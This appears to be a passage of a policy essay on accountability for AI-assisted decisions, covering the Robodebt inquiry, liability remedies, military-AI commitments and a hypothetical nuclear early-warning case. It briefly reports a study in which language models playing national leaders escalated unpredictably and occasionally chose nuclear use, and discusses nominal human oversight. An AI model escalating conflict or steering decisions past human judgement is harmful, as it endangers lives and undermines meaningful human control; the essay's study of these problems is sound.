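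The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and found people at several levels to blame. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister, had failed in his responsibility to make sure Cabinet was properly informed, according to a passage another minister read out in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality, The Daily Aus reported in *‘Crude and cruel’*, and recommended that the authorities investigate some individuals, whom she didn't name publicly.

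For much of the scheme, officials barely checked the debts, so there was often no reviewer to blame. Cabinet members were the ones who confirmed someone else's output, when they approved a proposal that officials had prepared. The Commission focused on who had controlled what Cabinet knew. That seems the right approach to decision support too, since an approver's responsibility depends heavily on what others chose to show them.

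The Commission also criticised the public service for divided responsibilities between agencies, department heads who lacked independence and "woefully inadequate record keeping", according to the Goulburn Post. There were culprits, but finding them took 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, held eight years after the scheme began. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't sanction those who had left.

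### What each remedy closes

One proposal is to hold the AI system itself responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports the usual objection, which Sparrow also makes, that punishing something that can't suffer is meaningless. Holding the system responsible could also let the people who chose it escape blame. Three other remedies are more promising.

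One approach makes the deploying organisation pay for harm from wrong outputs, whoever was at fault. In hiring, the employer chooses the software, the cut-off and the number of cases per reviewer, so it can do most to prevent errors. A wrongly excluded job applicant also wouldn't have to work out which of the people involved had failed her. But compensation doesn't identify who did wrong, and the money may come from people who did nothing, as when taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlement. She would also have to prove what she lost, which is difficult because she might not have got the job anyway. A fixed payment for every wrongful exclusion would remove the need for that proof, though employers would then pay for some errors that didn't affect who got the job.

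The second places duties on vendors to test for foreseeable errors and tell customers what they find. A manager can't explain a score that the vendor won't explain to him. These duties aren't enough on their own, because vendors don't control the employer's cut-off or how fast its reviewers work. Liability for defective products may not help Applicant 60. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed job.

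One option is to name an official who must give reasons for using the system and for its results. If that official were the person who clicks "approve", the law would create what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. American aviation rules already make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish argues that this didn't change as automation took over much of the control. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that review can become "procedural theater", in which someone is responsible on paper but relies too heavily on the machine. The named official should be whoever authorised the system and set the reviewers' workload, and should have the power to switch the system off.

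| Gap | Deploying organisation pays | Vendor tests and discloses | Named official gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Compensates the victim but blames nobody | Shows what the vendor knew | Identifies someone to blame, fairly only if they had real power |
| Moral accountability | Leaves it open | Gives reviewers something to explain | Closes it if the official understands the system |
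| Public accountability | Helps only if a case reaches court | Helps if regulators see the results | Closes it if a forum can question the official and check the records |
| Active responsibility | Gives the organisation a reason to prevent harm | Makes prevention part of the vendor's job | Makes prevention one person's job |

Ministers and department heads were already accountable for Robodebt, so the third remedy depends on records that outsiders can check. According to The Standard, the Commission recommended a legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way for affected people to seek a review. That would have helped many people years before the hearings began, because a few payslips could disprove a debt.

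None of the remedies guarantees that someone will be to blame for an error. If a careful employer uses a well-tested model and gives its reviewers enough time but wrongly rejects an applicant, there may be nobody at fault. The employer can still owe her an explanation, a second review and perhaps compensation.

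## Prohibitions that depend on who decided

Australia had a court and a royal commission that could demand records and question ministers about the welfare debts. Agreements between states rarely create a body with such powers, so more depends on their wording. Most commitments on military AI, and most suppliers' contract terms, require only that a human make the decision or take part in it.

### The sentence from Lima

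In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (remarks archived by the American Presidency Project). The leaders signed no joint text. Each government published its own account, and China's included the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

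The sentence doesn't mention AI, although the one before it does, and it is narrower than wording that Western nuclear powers had already used. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to software that a leader relies on to know what is happening. About 60 governments endorsed the same wording at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Two months later Xi agreed to the shorter sentence, possibly because it doesn't cover warning systems, though outsiders can only guess.

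In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That principle applies after the decision, so it doesn't limit what software may do beforehand.

### Declarations on military AI

The US government's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) has the support of more than 50 states, though not China or Russia. Its first version contained the "informing and executing" formula, which the US dropped in a revision later that year. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it explicitly covers decision-support systems. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, partly to reduce automation bias. It is unusual in addressing deference to AI, but a state can comply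 by running a training course, and such courses have a mixed record.

In 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026. Government experts in Geneva have been negotiating a text that describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening in those tasks. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If an officer has to approve each target, the system no longer fits the description, however little the officer does. The "approve" button in the vacancy example changes which rules apply in the same way.

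### What suppliers forbid

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The Pentagon replied that it didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier could not restrict lawful uses. After Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

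The two sides disagreed mostly about who may set limits and differed little on decision support. If the anonymous officers' account of Lavender is right, a person approved each name in about 20 seconds. That kept a human in the loop, so Anthropic's exception would not have stopped this use.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The published part bars its models from "independently direct[ing] autonomous weapons" where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from "assum[ing] other high-stakes decisions" that require a human's approval under the same rules. The second clause isn't limited to weapons, but a model that recommends an action hasn't assumed the decision if somebody then approves it. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy also exempts software that isn't part of a weapon.

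Supplier terms also work poorly for decisions that must be made in minutes. A defence official told the Washington Post that when Amodei was asked about using Claude against a missile heading for the United States, he answered that the military could call the company. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to allow missile defence.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place that month as part of the two countries' trade talks. US Treasury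 Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the second session. There appears to be no public report of what the second session achieved.

Before the US-China dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published a rule on human control as a result of the dialogue.

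If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding the leaders reached in Shenzhen on 19 November covers far more operations than the Lima sentence but requires less of the human in each. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Under that wording, the software makes the decisions and a human need only be involved, so the clerk who must stamp every complete form would satisfy it. Bessent also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

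It is also unclear what the agreement requires. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander must confirm each strike. Under the first reading, one signature could cover a thousand software-selected targets in a day. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that, when asked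 about guardrails on a "minimum basis", he told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

The incident channel may matter more than any of this wording, if it reaches the right people quickly. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

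### Twelve missiles on a screen

Suppose a nuclear-armed state uses AI to filter data from its satellites and radars. The software discards thousands of flashes as sunlight or wildfires, keeps 12, and reports an attack by 12 missiles with 94% confidence. The screen lists three responses: a large nuclear strike, a limited nuclear strike on the bases that fired, and dispersing the bombers while waiting. The leader has about six minutes to decide, the time Ronald Reagan complained about in his memoirs, and picks the limited strike.

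The Lima sentence applies to this case as follows:

- **"The need to maintain"**: The leaders affirmed a need and did not promise an act. "Maintain" takes existing practice as the standard, and computers have processed warning data since the Cold War, so the state can describe the new software as an upgrade.
- **"Human control"**: The leader is human and could have refused all three responses. Nothing in the phrase specifies how much time or information the leader must have.
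- **"Over the decision"**: Read narrowly, this is one act, the choice from the screen. The filtering, the confidence figure and the list of responses all came earlier.
- **"To use nuclear weapons"**: The software launched nothing. The phrase also leaves out decisions against using them, so a filter that wrongly discarded a real attack would not be covered either.

On paper, then, the state has kept the commitment. The leader chose among three responses, and he could in principle have thought of a fourth, such as phoning the other government. But if he would launch whenever he believed an attack was real, and never otherwise, the software's report determined whether he would use nuclear weapons, and he decided only how many. On a stricter reading, the state therefore breached the commitment when the software reported the attack, before any menu appeared.

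A different leader might have held back even if the attack were real. For that leader, the same report does not settle the decision, so there is no breach. Nobody outside could tell the two leaders apart, because both saw the same screen and may have pressed the same button.

The breach is easier to locate under the 2022 formula, because filtering is critical to informing the decision and no human took part in it. But the state could place a duty officer between the software and the leader to look at the 94% figure and forward it. That would count as human involvement, even though the officer could defer to the software as readily as the leader could.

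### What 94% means

The leader will probably read the figure as the chance that the attack is real, but it may only measure how closely the twelve flashes resemble the launches in the training data. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so the developers must have trained and tested the software on simulations, test launches and space rockets.

The chance that a reported attack is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand:

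P = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the chance of an attack on that day, d is the chance that the software reports a real attack, and f is the chance that it reports one when there is none. In an invented example, d is 99% and f is 1 in 10,000. On a quiet day, with p at 1 in 100,000, a report of an attack has a 9% chance of being right. In a severe crisis, with p at 1 in 1,000, a report from the same sensors and software has a 91% chance of being right.

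People around the leader can judge the political situation. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers misidentified them as a Soviet missile attack. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) reports that the warning came with 99.9% certainty. Officers at the North American air defence headquarters doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

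A second source helps even more. Suppose a separate radar detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times. On the quiet day, if the radar also shows missiles, the chance of a real attack rises from 9% to about 99%. If it shows none, the chance falls to about 0.5%. These figures assume that the two sources fail independently, which may not be true if one program filters the data from both.

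### Four ways to write the rule

A treaty could ban AI systems from deciding to use nuclear weapons. This would forbid a machine that launches by itself but little else, and it would affect hardly any lawful uses. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead. According to former officers, once someone switched it on, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command, then passed launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. Because the crew still had to act, even Perimeter might comply with the ban. The state in the early-warning case would also comply.

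The rule could instead forbid anyone to show AI-generated attack warnings or response options to a person with authority to launch. The early-warning state would breach it twice, once with the report and once with the menu. But the rule would also ban software that prevents false alarms, such as a filter trained to recognise the moon. Better filtering is a reasonable response to errors like the one in 1983, when Soviet satellites misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Exempting simple programs with hand-written rules would make the problem worse, since it could permit the software that failed to recognise the moon in 1960 and ban a trained model that would have recognised it.

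A narrower ban on AI-generated response options would sacrifice fewer benefits, because military planners already write nuclear options in advance and a leader gains little from new ones generated during a crisis. But software could still select, say, three of the planners' fifty options to display, so the ban would have to cover that selection too.

**Require conditions.** Under this approach the state may use AI if it meets four conditions.

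An information channel independent of the AI would let people see when the radar and satellite data disagree, and would help most in the case above. The United States already aims to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor. The condition would also require different software to process the data from each, and people to be able to see data the software hasn't summarised.

A minimum time before launch is a harder rule to adopt. A missile from a nearby submarine can land in perhaps ten minutes, so a ten-minute minimum would commit a country to absorbing such an attack before responding. The United States keeps the option of launching while an attack is under way. China has traditionally planned to retaliate afterwards, although the Pentagon says China is moving towards launching on warning. A minimum time might therefore appeal to China but not to the United States, and it would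 prevent fast responses to real attacks as well as to false alarms.

The condition that people write the options should also require them to include waiting and calling the other side, because a leader under pressure is likely to forget these. The last condition is to keep records, which are useful because nearly every warning is a false alarm rather than the start of a nuclear war. A 1980 US Senate report counted 147 false alarms over 18 months that were serious enough to need evaluation. Logs from false alarms and exercises would show whether officers ever contradicted the software and what they looked at first.

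A prohibition could adapt Colorado's presumption for employers and presume a breach whenever AI has filtered the warning or chosen the options, unless the state shows that a person assessed the evidence independently. The early-warning state would then have to produce proof, and it would have little if its leader picked a response in six minutes from one screen. A careful leader's state might also fail to prove independent judgement, because the proof would lie in records that no government would release. Employers have a regulator to satisfy and a reason to keep notes, but between states there is no forum for rebutting the presumption, and a government might prefer to leave it unrebutted.

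| Draft | Early-warning case | Lawful use it also catches | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the act of deciding | No breach | Hardly any | The state itself; others through spying or leaks |
| Ban specified inputs | Breach at the report and at the menu | Filters that prevent false alarms | Only someone allowed to see the interface |
| Require conditions | Breach, unless a separate channel, enough time, human-written options and records were in place | Fast responses to real attacks | Cleared domestic auditors; foreign governments in part, from published rules |
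| Presume a breach | Breach, unless the state rebuts it | Careful decisions that the state can't document openly | A body with access to secret records, which doesn't exist between states |

Conditions seem the most useful of the four, mainly because a state can adopt them alone and benefit even if its rival cheats. An independent channel, for example, protects a country from its own false alarms. The ban on deciding adds little but would be easy to agree on, so governments could sign it first and attach conditions later.

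### Why outsiders can't check

Secrecy about command systems is partly justified. An enemy who knew what the filter discards could disguise a real attack as noise, and one who knew what triggers a report could fake an attack. A government would be reckless to publish either, so demanding full transparency is unrealistic.

Arms control has mostly relied on things that satellites and inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors can't count ranking functions this way, because the same computer can run with or without one, and a technician could switch it back on the evening after an inspection. No international body inspects nuclear command software, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed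 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

A government could use a seeded-error test to learn whether its own people catch false warnings, and it could describe the method to a rival without revealing the interface. It would need to keep the test strictly separate from live systems. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning network and appeared as a mass Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data and found no sign of one.

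General-purpose models create a different difficulty, because they can rank and summarise information without anyone having built a decision-support system. An aide with five minutes to read ten intelligence reports can ask a language model what they mean. The answer will put some reports first, leave others out and perhaps suggest what to do, and the leader may take it for the aide's own briefing. A ban on "AI decision-support systems in nuclear command" might not cover this use, since the state never acquired such a system. A ban on all language models in the building would cover it, but would also stop staff from using one to translate a foreign broadcast.

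The default suggestions may not be neutral either. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five language models played the leaders of invented countries. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons. The models were older and the simulated world was simple, so the experiment is poor evidence about current systems, but it is a good reason to test them before an aide uses one.

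The supplier of a hosted model can log requests and refuse some of them, unless the model runs on a classified network that the supplier can't see into. With an open-weight model, it can do neither. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had used one to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no means of stopping it. The model had 13 billion parameters, which take up about 13 gigabytes at one byte each. That fits on a single good graphics card, so running the model doesn't require a data centre that satellites could photograph.

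A supplier's terms therefore bind mainly the customers who still need the supplier. For other customers, a rule about use depends on the state's own records and the auditors it lets in. The United States could have a cleared inspector general or a congressional committee do the auditing. It is hard to see who would do this in China, and an agreement that only one side can audit may not last.

### What a vague commitment can still do

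Diplomats can fairly reply that rivals will often accept only vague wording. In the Lima sentence, China publicly stated a position it had not endorsed in the stricter Seoul text. Planners in both countries now have to reckon with a public position against automatic launch, and officials who oppose automatic launch can quote their own president.

Vague statements have sometimes preceded detailed agreements. In 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspections. The declaration probably didn't cause the treaty, since both leaders had other reasons to want one, but it gave negotiators an agreed starting point. The five largest nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the declaration in January 2022, but a few weeks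 later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

The commitment can also do harm if people mistake it for a solution. A government that builds the early-warning system described above can truthfully say that it keeps a human in control, and critics must then explain why this isn't enough. In VOA's report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. The commitment doesn't set such limits, because any human approval satisfies it.

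The vague version is more useful as a basis for talks than as a rule. At Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to draw up "an action plan" for strategic stability, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks. Trade and finance officials lead the AI dialogue, and they are not the obvious people to discuss missile warning. Military officers could start by discussing whether "the decision to use nuclear weapons" includes the warning and the list of responses. Both governments could answer yes or no without revealing anything about their screens.
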